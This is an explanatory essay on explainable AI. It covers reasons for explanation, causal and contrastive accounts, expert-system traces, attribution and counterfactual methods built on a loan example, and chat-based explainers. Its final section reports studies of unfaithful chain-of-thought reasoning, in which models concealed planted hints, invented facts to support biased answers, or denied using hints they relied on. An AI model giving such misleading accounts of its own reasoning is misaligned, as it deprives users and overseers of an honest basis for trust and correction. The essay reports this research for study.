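# Why explainability matters in AI: questioning a system, guiding its learning, and supporting plans and trust

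## What an explanation is, and three reasons to want one from a machine

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the part of AI research that tries to make the decisions of computer systems understandable to people. Researchers were already working on it for expert systems, the programs of the 1970s and 1980s that applied rules written by specialists. Interest faded and later returned, largely because current systems learn from data, and their own designers often do not know what the systems have learned.

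A simple robot task shows what people want from an explanation. A simulated robotic arm is holding a cube. It can move, grab and release, and its goal is to bring a sphere to a certain place. Suppose the program controlling the arm moves it to the sphere and tries to grab, but the sphere stays where it is. An onlooker will ask why the program didn't release the cube first. If the program can learn, it has to work out that the grab failed because the hand was full, not because the sphere was too heavy or the arm stopped a little short. Whoever knows the cause can plan the task properly (release the cube, move, grab, move again, release) and predict that grabbing any other object with a full hand would also fail.

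The task and the three reasons come from Hjörleifur Rörbeck's master's thesis at Reykjavik University, *Self-Explaining Artificial Intelligence* (2022), but the failure does not. Rörbeck writes in the abstract that explainability provides *interrogability*, meaning that an outsider can investigate why a system did what it did, or why some things happened and not others. It can also *guide an autonomous learner*, because finding explanations for failure or success helps the learner discover how the world works. Finally, it provides *transparency*, since useful explanations can form the basis of plans, summaries, justifications and predictions. The wording of these reasons is Rörbeck's, though other researchers want many of the same things.

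Rörbeck uses "transparency" for that last function to mean something closer to usefulness, which is odd because the word usually means being able to see inside something. Eberding and colleagues (2024), in the same line of research, say more directly that most XAI work explains the system, while they want an explanation of the system's surroundings from which the system can derive a plan.

### Other lists of reasons

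Most lists of reasons to want explanations come from people who build or check systems, and the reasons reflect that work. Samek, Wiegand and Müller (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, give four: verifying the system, improving it, learning from it, and complying with legislation. Their example for verification is a model that predicted patients' risk of dying from pneumonia. It rated asthmatic patients with heart problems as much less likely to die than healthy people. This was true in the data because doctors had kept those patients under strict supervision. Using the model to guide treatment would have led to deaths, and any doctor who could see what it had learned would have objected at once.

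The Centre for Assuring Autonomy at the University of York also gives four reasons for explaining: to justify, to correct, to improve and to discover. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) starts instead from the person affected by a decision, who may want to understand it, contest it, or find out what to change to get a better result next time.

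All of these involve interrogability and, more or less, the use of explanations as a basis for something further, such as a justification to a regulator or an applicant's plan for next year. By "improvement", Samek and colleagues mean that engineers find a system's weaknesses and repair them, which is different from Rörbeck's learner despite the resemblance. Rörbeck explicitly objects that whoever trains the model has to study the interpretation and act on it, so the model is not improving itself. The York guidance likewise treats explanation as an aid to correcting an algorithm during training.

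*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) continues the habit, listing regulation, learning from models that exceed human experts, and better design of future models as reasons for interpreting models. Two of its examples show people learning from models. In chess, researchers extracted new concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters. Mamba, a neural network design, drew on a mechanism researchers had found inside earlier language models.

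The idea of a learner explaining things to itself is therefore unusual among engineers, though psychologists would find it ordinary. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, reports that the primary function of explanation among people is learning, and that trying to explain something can improve a person's understanding even when the explanation is wrong. Kristinn Thórisson, who supervised Rörbeck's thesis, goes further in *The 'Explanation Hypothesis' in General Self-Supervised Learning* (2021). He proposes that no machine can learn generally and without a teacher unless it generates explanations for its own use.

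### Causes and counterfactuals

Rörbeck defines an explanation as a compact description that refers to one or more causal relations, such that the outcome would have been different if those relations had been absent or structured differently. This definition depends on what counts as a cause. Miller, a computer scientist then at the University of Melbourne, surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. Most of the accounts of causation he describes rest on an idea he traces to David Hume, that one event caused another if the second would not have occurred without the first.

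In an everyday example, a door stayed shut because it was locked. This explanation is true because the door would have opened if it had been unlocked. A statement of what would have happened under some other condition is a *counterfactual*. Rörbeck values such statements because an experiment can check them, in this case by unlocking the door and trying the handle.

The test needs some care. In one of Miller's examples, a man presses the remote control for his car after his wife has already turned the key in the lock. Her key unlocked the car, yet without it the car would have been open all the same, because the remote would have done the job. More formal definitions also have to keep irrelevant events out. The one Miller recommends to AI researchers, by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, sets three conditions, given here informally:

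- The cause and the event both really happened.
- With some other values for the variables in the cause, the event would not have happened.
- The cause contains nothing superfluous.

Wachter and colleagues apply the counterfactual form to a refused loan. The applicant earned £30,000 a year, and the bank would have offered the loan if the applicant had earned £45,000. In the general form, a system returned the score *p* because a set of variables *V* had the values *v*₁, *v*₂ and so on, and it would have returned *p*′ if those values had been *v*₁′, *v*₂′ and so on, with every other variable unchanged. Ideally the values change as little as possible, but even a small change doesn't help an applicant who cannot make it.

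A counterfactual of this kind describes what a decision depends on, whether or not that dependence is sensible. For example, a woman might trust a colleague because he is a Capricorn. "Had he been born in June, she would not trust him" is then a correct account of her belief but a poor guide to whom one should trust. Knowing what a decision depends on may be enough for a loan applicant, but it is not enough for a robot that has to act in the world, because the robot needs to know what its surroundings will do.

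### Why this and not that

Miller's best-known finding is that when people ask why something happened, they generally want to know why it happened rather than something else, usually what they had expected. Such a *contrastive question* has the form "why A and not B?". Philosophers call A the fact and B the foil.

What counts as a good answer depends on the foil. If someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door, "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the alternative was leaving it closed. It doesn't help if they wondered why she didn't turn on the air conditioning instead, because being hot is just as good a reason to do that. The contrast also makes the question easier to answer. Miller imagines a program that sorts pictures of arthropods and has labelled one a spider. To explain why it chose "spider" rather than "beetle", the program only has to point out that the animal has eight legs,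 while a beetle has six. A complete explanation of the label would also have to cover eyes, wings and stingers.

A single refused loan can raise several kinds of contrast. Someone might ask why the bank refused the loan instead of offering a smaller one, why it refused this applicant but accepted her neighbour, or why it refused her this year but accepted her last year. Each question calls for a different answer. People tend to leave the foil, the case they are comparing against, unsaid and rely on the listener to infer it from tone and context, which a machine may be bad at. Miller also cites two philosophers, Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber, who hold that some questions have no foil, because people sometimes ask out of plain curiosity and want the whole uninterrupted chain of causes.

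### Finding a cause and telling someone about it

Miller distinguishes two activities that the word "explanation" covers. The first is the cognitive activity of working out the causes of an event and selecting a few of them as the explanation. It includes *abduction*, which is reasoning back from an observation to the hypothesis that would best explain it. The second is the social activity of passing knowledge to somebody else, in which the explainer chooses what to pass on according to what that person already believes.

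Miller thinks much XAI research stops after the first half. A printed chain of causes is not yet an explanation, because a lay user may be unable to use it. People rarely expect the full chain, which for a bouncing ball would go back to the Big Bang, and instead pick one or two causes. They also find statistics unsatisfying without a cause, so an applicant told that "most applicants like you default" will still want to know why.

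The same cause can be explained in several ways. *Explaining Explaining* (Nirenburg, McShane and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example. A doctor can tell a patient that an iron deficiency is making her tired, that she would feel less tired if she had kept taking her supplement, or that she will have more energy if she takes it regularly from now on. The last explanation also gives her part of a plan for feeling better.

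A machine that explains things to itself can skip most of the social side of explanation, because it doesn't have to read a listener or choose the right tone. It still has to identify the real cause, which is harder.

The person giving an explanation and the person receiving it may also want different things. Miller notes that if the purpose is to win a person's trust, a less likely but more convincing explanation may serve the explainer better than the true one. A *justification* is similar in that it gives reasons why a decision is good, which may not be the reasons that produced it.

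### Faithful and plausible, trusted and trustworthy

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an account of an AI model's output *plausible* if it convinces people and *faithful* if it accurately reflects how the model reached that output. Similarly, when an employee who overslept blames the traffic, the excuse is plausible because everyone knows about the traffic, but it isn't faithful because traffic had nothing to do with the delay. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that researchers often conflate the two, and describe a judge who reads a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with an account of how the model arrived at it. If the account is convincing but false, the judge may be worse off than with no account.

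Asking people whether an explanation seems right measures its plausibility, but cannot establish whether it matches how the model works. As Jacovi and Goldberg point out, people who understood the model well enough to judge that would not need the explanation. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and treats the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations as an ethical issue.

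A parallel distinction applies to the people who rely on a system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes trust as an attitude and trustworthiness as a property of whoever or whatever is trusted. People can trust someone who is deeply untrustworthy. In the talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill mentions the savers who trusted Bernard Madoff with their money. O'Neill calls more trust "a stupid aim" and wants people to trust the trustworthy and no one else.

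Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020) turn this into a definition for AI in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*. A system is trustworthy with respect to a stated commitment, such as giving correct credit scores, if it can keep that commitment. A loan officer trusts the system if she believes it will keep the commitment and accepts the risk of being wrong. If nothing is at stake, she isn't trusting it. Her trust is *warranted* if the system's trustworthiness causes it. One test is to make the system worse without telling her and see whether her trust falls. If she relies on the system because its interface looks polished, her trust won't fall, and it was unwarranted even if the system was excellent.

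On this view, a good explanation should lower trust when the system does not deserve it. Finding out whether explanations have that effect on real users requires experiments.

### Neural networks and the case against them

People can read the reason for a rule-based program's conclusion directly, but most current AI doesn't make its reasons so easy to find. Wachter and colleagues reproduce an example in which a rule-based system recommends a tax cut because inflation is high and there is a trade deficit, the two conditions its rule requires.

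It consists of *neural networks*, which are large mathematical functions made of simple units in layers. Each unit multiplies each number from the layer before by a weight, adds up the results, and passes on a transformed total. A training procedure, rather than a person, sets the weights. It repeatedly compares the network's outputs with the desired ones and adjusts all the weights slightly until the outputs are good. Whatever the network has learned about loans or pneumonia lies in those weights and in how they act together. A network may have millions of weights, and the largest have vastly more. Anyone can print them out, but no line of the printout need correspond to "income" or "asthma", and the effect of each weight depends on a great many others.

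Such networks are therefore often called black boxes. Samek and colleagues recall the 37th move in the second game between the Go champion Lee Sedol and AlphaGo, a program built by DeepMind. An expert watching said he had never seen a human play that move. The move decided the game, and during the match nobody could tell why the program had chosen it.

Researchers can still study a network from outside, but Rörbeck distinguishes the resulting *interpretation*, which people obtain by analysing a model afterwards, from an explanation, which names the relevant causes. Many others do not make this distinction. Jacovi and Goldberg use "interpretability" and "explainability" interchangeably, and Miller equates them. A naturalist who works out why a bird nests where it does by watching it is interpreting, whereas a builder who gives the reasons for choosing a site is explaining. Rörbeck's own example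 is an image classifier that appeared to recognise horses. Analysis showed that it was responding to a watermark on the photographs, which was valuable to know about the classifier but taught nobody anything about horses.

Rörbeck concludes from this that neural networks are at best interpretable, and that none can yet produce a valid explanation of its own operation. The argument is that they learn which things go together but not what causes what, so they cannot trace an outcome back through a chain of causes or defend an account of it. Rörbeck instead wants *self-explanation*, in which the system itself explains its behaviour, its knowledge and its surroundings. Two years later, Nirenburg and colleagues wrote more bluntly that generative AI techniques "are, and will remain, unexplainable".

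There are grounds for caution about this position. The conclusion follows partly from Rörbeck's definition, which counts an explanation as valid only if the system can support it with arguments that refer to causal relations. Rörbeck discusses a rival definition, by Sebastian Palacio and colleagues, under which describing facts in a way that helps someone understand them is enough. Networks do much better by that looser standard. The thesis also offers little experimental support. It analyses two systems of a different design, AERA and NARS, with worked examples such as the robot arm, but does not test them against a neural network on the same task. Thórisson helped to develop AERA, and the thesis's co-advisor, Pei Wang, created NARS.

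Parts of the claim can be tested. Language models, which are neural networks, now give fluent reasons for their answers when asked. Researchers can change what a model relied on and check whether its stated reasons change too. They can also train a network on explanations and measure whether it performs better on *held-out tasks*, which are kept out of its training.

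## How a system answers why, why not and what if

Interrogability, as Rörbeck calls it, depends on whether anyone can get an answer to "why", "why not" or "what if". The answers can come only from what the program stored when it ran or from what someone learns by running it again.

Suppose a bank scores its applicants with this formula, where money is in thousands of pounds:

score = 0.04 × income − 0.5 × missed payments − 0.02 × debt

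The bank approves anyone who scores at least 1.0. One applicant earns £40,000, has missed one payment and owes £15,000. Her score is 1.6 − 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.8, so the bank refuses her. The formula is small enough that anyone can check an explanation by hand.

### Showing the rules

MYCIN, which Stanford researchers developed in the 1970s, advised doctors on treating infections. Specialists supplied its medical knowledge as rules. One rule was that if an organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test) and round, there is strong evidence, rated 0.8 out of 1, that it is *Neisseria*.

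MYCIN worked backwards from its goal. To identify an organism, it looked up the rules that could identify one. The conditions of those rules became new goals, which it met by trying further rules or by putting a question to the doctor. It recorded this process as a tree with an entry for each goal, as Scott, Clancey and colleagues describe in *Methods for Generating Explanations*. Each entry listed the rules the program had tried, whether each had succeeded and, if not, why it had failed.

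Doctors could move up the tree with the command WHY, from a question on the screen to the goal behind it, or down with HOW, from a conclusion to its evidence. In one consultation, a question appeared about whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor typed WHY. The program printed the goal (finding the organism's category), three facts it already had, and the rule that would use the doctor's answer. A second WHY brought up the next goal, identifying the organism. The doctor then typed HOW to find out where the gram stain result had come from, and got the reply "You said so", with the number of the question.

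MYCIN could use the same tree to answer "why not". If a doctor asked why it had ruled out an organism, the program looked for the rules that would have identified that organism and reported why they had failed. The *Neisseria* rule, for instance, fails for a rod-shaped organism. This was only half of a contrastive answer, because the doctor still had to compare the failed rules with the successful ones.

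A trace is less useful for "what if". Wachter and colleagues point out that MYCIN might still have suspected *Neisseria* if the organism had been a different shape, despite the shape condition in the *Neisseria* rule. The only way to know is to run the program again with the changed fact.

A trace would show the refused applicant the arithmetic. That answer is faithful and complete, and she can check it against her bank statements. But it doesn't explain why a single missed payment should count as much as £25,000 of debt.

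Swartout's *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (1981) describes the same gap in the Digitalis Advisor, an MIT program that recommended doses of a heart drug. In 1979, medical students and fellows asked questions aloud while running the program. One asked why it was recommending a temporary reduction, and Swartout had to explain in person that the patient was about to have surgery, which can make people more sensitive to the drug. The programmers knew this when they wrote the rule, but the program could follow the rule without that knowledge. Swartout compares this to baking a cake without knowing what the baking powder is for.

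Traces also contain a lot of bookkeeping. When the Digitalis Advisor described how it had checked a patient's thyroid function, it included every change to its internal lists and reported setting a "factor of reduction" to 0.67. A doctor could easily miss that the dose was about to go down.

Swartout's solution was XPLAIN, a system that wrote the dosing program. It started from a store of medical facts and some general principles, such as giving less of a drug to patients with a condition that makes its side effects worse. While writing the program, it recorded the fact and principle behind each step. If a doctor asked why the program needed the patient's potassium level, XPLAIN could use this record to explain that low potassium makes other parts of the heart more likely to take over setting the pace, which can lead to a dangerous rhythm. Digitalis has the same effect, so the program lowers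 the dose if potassium is low.

This is a much better answer, but someone has to supply the facts and principles in a form that a machine can use to write a program. XPLAIN knew only three of the conditions that make patients more sensitive to digitalis.

### Replaying the decision

A program that acts for an hour may apply thousands of rules, more than anyone wants to read. Debrief, the system described in *Agents that Learn to Explain Themselves* (Johnson, 1994), found reasons by experiment instead of listing the rules. It answered questions about a program that flew simulated fighter aircraft. Whenever the program made a kind of decision that the designers wanted to explain, Debrief stored what had changed in the situation since the previous such decision.

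After the mission, a user could ask why the pilot had started using its weapons. Debrief then worked as follows:

1. It reconstructed the situation at the moment of the decision.
2. It ran the decision procedure again, disconnected from the simulated aircraft, to check that the pilot would still make the same choice.
3. It removed one feature of the situation and ran the procedure once more. If the choice changed, the feature had mattered.
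4. It did the same with the other features, and noted which actions the pilot would have chosen instead.

Debrief needed seven of these altered runs to explain the weapons decision, two to establish that the enemy aircraft mattered and five to find out which facts about it mattered. Its answer listed the facts, including that the pilot had already chosen a path for the interception. It also stated that in slightly different circumstances the pilot might have flown towards the enemy aircraft to close the distance. A user learned why the pilot acted and what the alternative was without reading any rules.

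Debrief applies the counterfactual test for a cause directly, so it has the same problems as the test. If a decision has two sufficient reasons, as with the car that either the key or the remote would have unlocked, removing only one doesn't change the decision, and Debrief could miss both. It could also miss a reason that was the absence of something, such as a second enemy. Johnson avoided the second problem by having programmers record missing information as "unknown".

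Removing a feature can also be ambiguous. An applicant for a loan must have some income, so a replay of the bank's decision needs a replacement value. Suppose the average applicant earns £50,000, has missed 0.4 payments and owes £10,000, which gives a score of 1.6. Giving the refused applicant an average income raises her score from 0.8 to 1.2, and giving her an average payment record raises it to 1.1. Either change would get her the loan. With an average debt she would score only 0.9 and still be refused, so debt seems not to matter. But if "removing" her debt means setting it to zero, she scores 1.1 and the bank approves her. Both replays are correct, so whether debt seems to matter depends on the replacement value.

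Fighter pilots from the US Naval Reserve tried Debrief and found its explanations very helpful for checking whether the simulated pilot behaved sensibly. But they kept questioning the explanations. When Debrief stated that the rules of engagement allowed an attack, they wanted to know how the simulated pilot had decided that, and Johnson extended the system to answer. Johnson reports the pilots' reactions but no measurements.

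van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso (2004), in *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior*, built something simpler for a US Army training game. The player commands about 120 soldiers, and the game's AI breaks each order into smaller tasks for squads and individuals. It logs every shot and every change of task, which can come to tens of thousands of records per mission. Afterwards the player can replay the mission, click on a soldier and choose from a menu of five questions about the platoon, such as what its mission is or how much ammunition it has left.

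None of the five is a "why" question. The game could not explain why soldiers should secure the perimeter before they attack a building, because it stored the order of the steps but not the reason for it. Swartout had described the same problem 23 years earlier. The developers also removed questions about the smaller units, partly because the answers revealed behaviour that did not match Army doctrine. Yet revealing such behaviour is one of the main reasons to question a system.

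Langley, Meadows and colleagues (2017), in *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, set a higher standard. They have in mind a robot that makes its own plans, carries them out with little supervision and then reports to a human. It needs four abilities:

- It can explain the decisions it made while planning, including which alternatives it considered and what it expected from each.
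- It can report what it did, in as much or as little detail as the listener wants.
- It can explain where events departed from the plan, how it adapted, and what it would have done in other situations.
- It can put all this in terms of beliefs, goals and activities that people recognise.

A robot can meet the first demand only if it keeps the plans it rejected, which serve no other purpose in most programs. Langley and colleagues therefore want such robots to record everything they consider and do. They knew of no system with all four abilities. They say both Debrief and the Army game answered counterfactual questions, but van Lent and colleagues write that the game, unlike Debrief, did not run "what if" simulations.

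### Dividing the result among the inputs

A neural network's internal states are easy to record but hard to interpret. Its inputs are usually understandable, and anyone who can run the network can change them and see how the output changes. An *attribution* method uses such runs, or calculations on the network, to assign each input a share of the output.

One widely used method comes from game theory. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out in 1953 how to divide the proceeds of a joint project fairly among people who had contributed unequally. In an attribution, the inputs take the place of the people. The share of input *i* is

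φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here *n* is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set *S* of inputs that leaves out *i*. In the simplest version, *v*(*S*) is the model's output when the inputs in *S* have the applicant's values and all others have their average values. The second bracket is therefore the effect of switching input *i* from its average value to the applicant's.

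That effect can depend on which inputs have already switched, so the formula averages it over every possible order of switching. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which the inputs in *S*, and no others, come before *i*.

In the loan formula, the order makes no difference, because the score is a simple sum. Each share is the weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant and the average:

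| Input | Applicant | Average | Attribution | Value that would be enough for approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 40 | 50 | −0.4 | 45 |
| Missed payments | 1 | 0.4 | −0.3 | 0 |
| Debt | 15 | 10 | −0.1 | 5 |

The three attributions add up to −0.8, which is the gap between her score and the average of 1.6. They explain reasonably well why she scored badly. She earns much less than most applicants, her payment record is somewhat worse, and her debt is only a little higher.

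If she pays her debt down to £5,000, her score rises to exactly 1.0 and she gets the loan, although the attribution could easily lead her to dismiss the debt. The attribution measures how far her debt pulls her score below the average applicant's, which is not far. It contains no information about the approval line, or about how much she could gain by owing less than average.

The calculation can also explain the decision instead of the score, counting approval as 1 and refusal as 0. If we start from the average applicant and switch any one input, the bank still approves. It also approves if we switch debt and one other input. It refuses only when both income and missed payments are switched, so each of them gets an attribution of −½ and debt gets zero. Yet paying off £10,000 of debt would reverse the decision. An explanation of why the bank refused therefore does not reliably show what would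 change its decision.

People do confuse answers to "why" with answers to "what if". In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about a neural network that assessed applications for a higher credit card limit. The participants saw three kinds of explanation, including Shapley attributions and counterfactuals, and generally understood what each explanation stated. When an explanation didn't contain what they wanted to know, they often made up an answer without noticing. For example, a user may see that an input lowered the score and wrongly infer that raising the input would help.

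Attributions also depend on choices that users rarely see. With the same formula and the same applicant, the attributions would be +1.6, −0.5 and −0.3 if the bank compared her with someone who has no income, no debt and no missed payments. Her income would now count in her favour, and the missed payment would be the main reason for refusing her.

Researchers have found the same kind of conflict in practice. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) compares six explanation methods on four real datasets and eight models, and finds that the methods often disagree. Practitioners had no principled way to choose between them. Some disagreements may arise because the methods answer slightly different questions, as in the loan example, but knowing this does not help a bank employee who has to give an applicant one answer.

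The calculation can also take many runs of the model. Three inputs need only 8 runs, one for each combination, but the 23 inputs in the credit dataset that Xuan and colleagues started from would need more than eight million. Practical tools therefore estimate the shares or use shortcuts that suit a particular type of model. Many of the combinations also describe people who could not exist, such as someone who has missed 0.4 payments.

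### Searching for a change that would work

An applicant who wants to know how to get the loan can ask for a counterfactual instead. Wachter and colleagues find one by turning the usual training procedure around. Training keeps the data fixed and adjusts the network's weights. Their search keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the applicant's data, looking for the version of her that would get a different answer while staying as close as possible to the real one. It solves

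min over *x*′, max over λ: λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

In this expression, *x* is the real applicant, *x*′ the altered one, *f* the model's output and *y*′ the score she needs. The first term is large if the altered applicant's score is far from *y*′, and the second is large if *x*′ differs a lot from *x*. The number λ sets the balance between them. In practice, the search finds the best *x*′ for one value of λ, then repeats with a larger λ until the score is close enough to the target.

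Most of the difficulty lies in deciding what "close" means. A difference of one missed payment is hard to compare with a difference of £1,000. Wachter and colleagues suggest this distance:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of input *k*. Half of all applicants lie within this distance of the median, so a change counts for less on an input where applicants vary widely. Using absolute differences also tends to produce answers that change only one or two inputs, and these answers are easier to explain and act on.

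Suppose the median absolute deviation is £10,000 for income and £8,000 for debt. Raising the applicant's income by £5,000 then has a distance of 0.5, and cutting her debt by £10,000 has a distance of 1.25. The search would recommend earning more. It would recommend paying off debt only if debts varied more than twice as widely as incomes. The recommendation reflects how other applicants differ from one another and has little to do with which change she would find easier.

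A poor choice of distance gives much stranger advice. If the search minimised the sum of squared differences without scaling, she would need to earn £32 more, owe £16 less and have missed 0.6 payments instead of one. Wachter and colleagues had the same problem with a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam results. They asked what would have to be different for a student to get an average prediction. The unscaled search returned fractional and negative values for race, which the data recorded only as 0 or 1. When they restricted race to those two values, one student with a grade point average of 3.7 would have needed an average of −1.6. Scaling each input by its spread brought the grades back into a sensible range.

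The same experiment showed that a counterfactual can expose unfair treatment. For black students, the counterfactuals included changing race to white, which is evidence that the network's predictions depended on race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only some of the things a decision depends on.

There is rarely a single right counterfactual. The applicant could get her loan by earning £45,000, by owing £5,000, by earning £42,500 and owing £10,000, or through many other combinations. Wachter and colleagues suggest giving people several different counterfactuals, which the search can find by starting from different random points. This helps, but someone still has to decide which ones to show and how many, and an applicant who sees only the income route may never learn about the others.

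Some of the options may also be impossible. She cannot go back and make the payment she missed. If she sells her car to pay off the debt, she may lose the job she drives to. The counterfactual assumes everything else stays the same, but one change often brings others. For this reason, Wachter and colleagues mention calculating changes in income and career together. Their counterfactuals also describe the current model, so the advice may be out of date if the bank changes its formula before she applies again.

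For a network that recognises pictures, a search of this kind often finds a change that people can barely see, yet the network gives the altered picture a completely different label. Researchers who study how to fool networks have used such searches for years. The altered picture is a correct counterfactual for that network, but it explains nothing to a person. Wachter and colleagues conclude that the altered example must be something that could really occur, and that this is at least as important as being close to the original.

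### Asking in ordinary language

All these methods assume that the user knows which one to ask for. MYCIN's developers already wanted doctors to be able to type ordinary questions, so they gave the program a dictionary of about 1,400 words and some 50 sentence patterns for interpreting them. Language models now make ordinary questions much easier to handle. But they could also invent a fluent answer that may not be faithful to the system being explained, so several recent systems use the language model only to interpret the question and leave the answer to a separate tool.

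*Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla, 2026) describes a system that answers questions about a model for diagnosing heart disease. When someone asks what the model predicted for patient 42 and why, a language model chooses from twenty functions, including Shapley attributions, a counterfactual search and one that changes an input and shows the new prediction. The system runs the chosen functions and displays the results in prewritten templates. It doesn't send the results to the language model, so the language model cannot misreport them, and no patient records reach the company that runs the language model.

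The language model can still choose the wrong function or the wrong patient. The researchers tested six language models, none among the strongest available at the time, on 343 turns of conversation. The models got everything right in 72% to 90% of cases. TalkToModel, an earlier system with a specially trained language model, had reached at most 76.8%, though on a different test. When users did not specify a patient, two of the models sometimes filled in patient 0 or patient 1 without notifying the user, who would then see an accurate explanation of the wrong patient's diagnosis. The interface displays the function call, so an attentive user could catch the mistake.

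Barbu and colleagues also compared the system with a conventional dashboard of charts and sliders that offered the same explanations. They recruited ten people with healthcare backgrounds but excluded five for poor-quality responses. Using the chat, four of the remaining five found the input that had contributed most to one patient's prediction. With the dashboard, all five instead named the input that mattered most across all patients, because the charts for one patient and for all patients were side by side. When asked which model was making the predictions, one participant wrongly named the language model they were chatting with.

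The three participants who gave interviews wanted a tool that combined both. *Explainability Assistant* (2026) describes an earlier trial of the same system with models of energy consumption, in which all three experts preferred the chat. Samples this small can reveal what mistakes people make, but can't be used to estimate how common those mistakes are.

Others divide the work in a similar way. In *GLARE* (2026), a language model translates a question about an image classifier into a logical query, for example about which conditions are necessary or sufficient for a label. A diagnostic chatbot in *Towards Explainable Conversational AI for Early Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (2025) tells users why it is asking each follow-up question, much as MYCIN did when a doctor typed WHY. It also shows the three most likely diagnoses after every answer, so users can see how they change.

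Conversing with a system does not always correct a user's misunderstanding. Xuan and colleagues gave their nine interviewees access to more explanations through a dashboard and a chatbot, and found that neither reliably corrected mistakes the interviewees had already made. *Explanations as Dialogues* (2026) makes the related criticism that even conversational systems present explanations as finished products instead of working them out with the user.

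Xuan and colleagues then built a chatbot that checks whether the explanation on the screen can answer the user's question. If it can't, the chatbot explains why and supplies one that can. The refused applicant might ask whether her small attribution for debt means that paying it off is pointless. Such a chatbot would explain that the attribution only compares her with the average applicant, then show her that reducing her debt to £5,000 would be enough for approval. In an online study with 316 participants, this approach made people significantly better at recognising conclusions that an explanation did not support.

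## Whether a neural network's account of itself is true

When a doctor typed WHY, MYCIN answered from a record of the rules it had tried. A language model has no such record. It produces an explanation the same way it produces any other text, by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. It was trained on an enormous amount of human writing, in which people often give reasons for things, so it can produce a plausible reason for almost any answer, including one it reached in a different way from the one the reason describes.

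Suppose the bank replaces its formula with a language model, which refuses the applicant and explains that she owes too much. Her debt may have decided the matter, or the model may have reacted to her postcode, and she would get the same letter either way. To find out which, researchers can change what the model reads and see whether its explanation changes to match, or examine the calculations inside the network.

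### Planting a hint

Most current language models write out some reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a *chain of thought*. It became popular because it improves answers to complex problems. It also looks like an explanation of the answer, and the standard test of whether it is a faithful one goes like this:

1. Give the model a multiple-choice question and note its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different option, such as a remark that a professor favours B.
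3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Count how many of those chains of thought mention the hint.

The third step applies the counterfactual test for a cause, so a complete account of the answer would include the hint.

Suppose a model switches to the hinted option on 200 questions and mentions the hint in 50 of those cases, a rate of 25%. Models vary from one run to the next, so some of these switches would have happened without the hint. If each question has four options and the model also switches 20 times to each of the other two options, then about 20 of the 200 switches would probably have happened without the hint. Excluding them gives a corrected rate of 50 out of 180, or 28%.

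Turpin, Michael and colleagues established this kind of test in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, early models from OpenAI and Anthropic, on 13 sets of reasoning problems. In one version, the right answer to every worked example in the prompt was option A. In another, the user suggested an answer. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and the models produced explanations that supported their wrong answers without mentioning the pattern in the examples or the user's suggestion.

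In some of its reasoning, the model changed facts to fit the biased answer. One question was whether "Wayne Rooney shot from outside the eighteen" is a plausible sentence about sport. The model correctly explained that the eighteen-yard box is part of football when the bias was absent, but wrote that the phrase probably came from American football or golf when it was present. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) also describes later cases in which models denied seeing any hint in a question while using it to answer.

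Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic repeated the test in 2025 on *reasoning models*, which developers train to write long chains of thought. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* covers six kinds of hint, some innocent, like a professor's opinion, and others that should have raised concern, like a note that the user had obtained the answer through unauthorised access. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39%. Further training that rewarded only correct answers raised the rate at first, but it levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on a harder set.

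Newer measurements are higher. *Lie to Me* (2026) gives a rate of 69.7% or 82.6% for a group of reasoning models, depending on which automatic classifier decides whether a chain of thought has acknowledged the hint. Comparing these figures with those from 2025 is risky, because the choice of classifier alone changes the rate by about 13 points and the earlier figures came from other models. Still, there is some evidence of real progress in an earlier comparison that *Lie to Me* describes, where three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than models without such training.

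The models acknowledged hints more often in their chains of thought than in their final answers. Someone who reads only the final answer, such as a loan applicant, therefore gets a less faithful account than a developer who can also read the chain of thought. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) is about the same gap between chains of thought and final answers.

### Is leaving something out the same as being wrong?

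*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model's written reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint that influenced its answer. People also leave most causes out of their explanations without being considered dishonest. If a model works through a problem properly and the hint only decides between two close options, its written steps may be accurate but incomplete.

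This is a fair criticism of the way people quote the rates, since a score of 25% does not mean the other 75% of explanations are false. But it doesn't apply to the football example, where the model misdescribed the sport to reach the answer it was biased towards. The omissions weren't simply due to a lack of space either, since Chen and colleagues found that chains of thought that omitted the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it.

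A hint that gives away the answer is also unusually easy to use without writing anything down, as Von Arx, Deng and colleagues at METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, argued in 2025. When they designed hints that a model could use only by working something out first, the written reasoning nearly always showed that the model had used the hint. On this view, written reasoning is good evidence whenever the model needed it to do the task.

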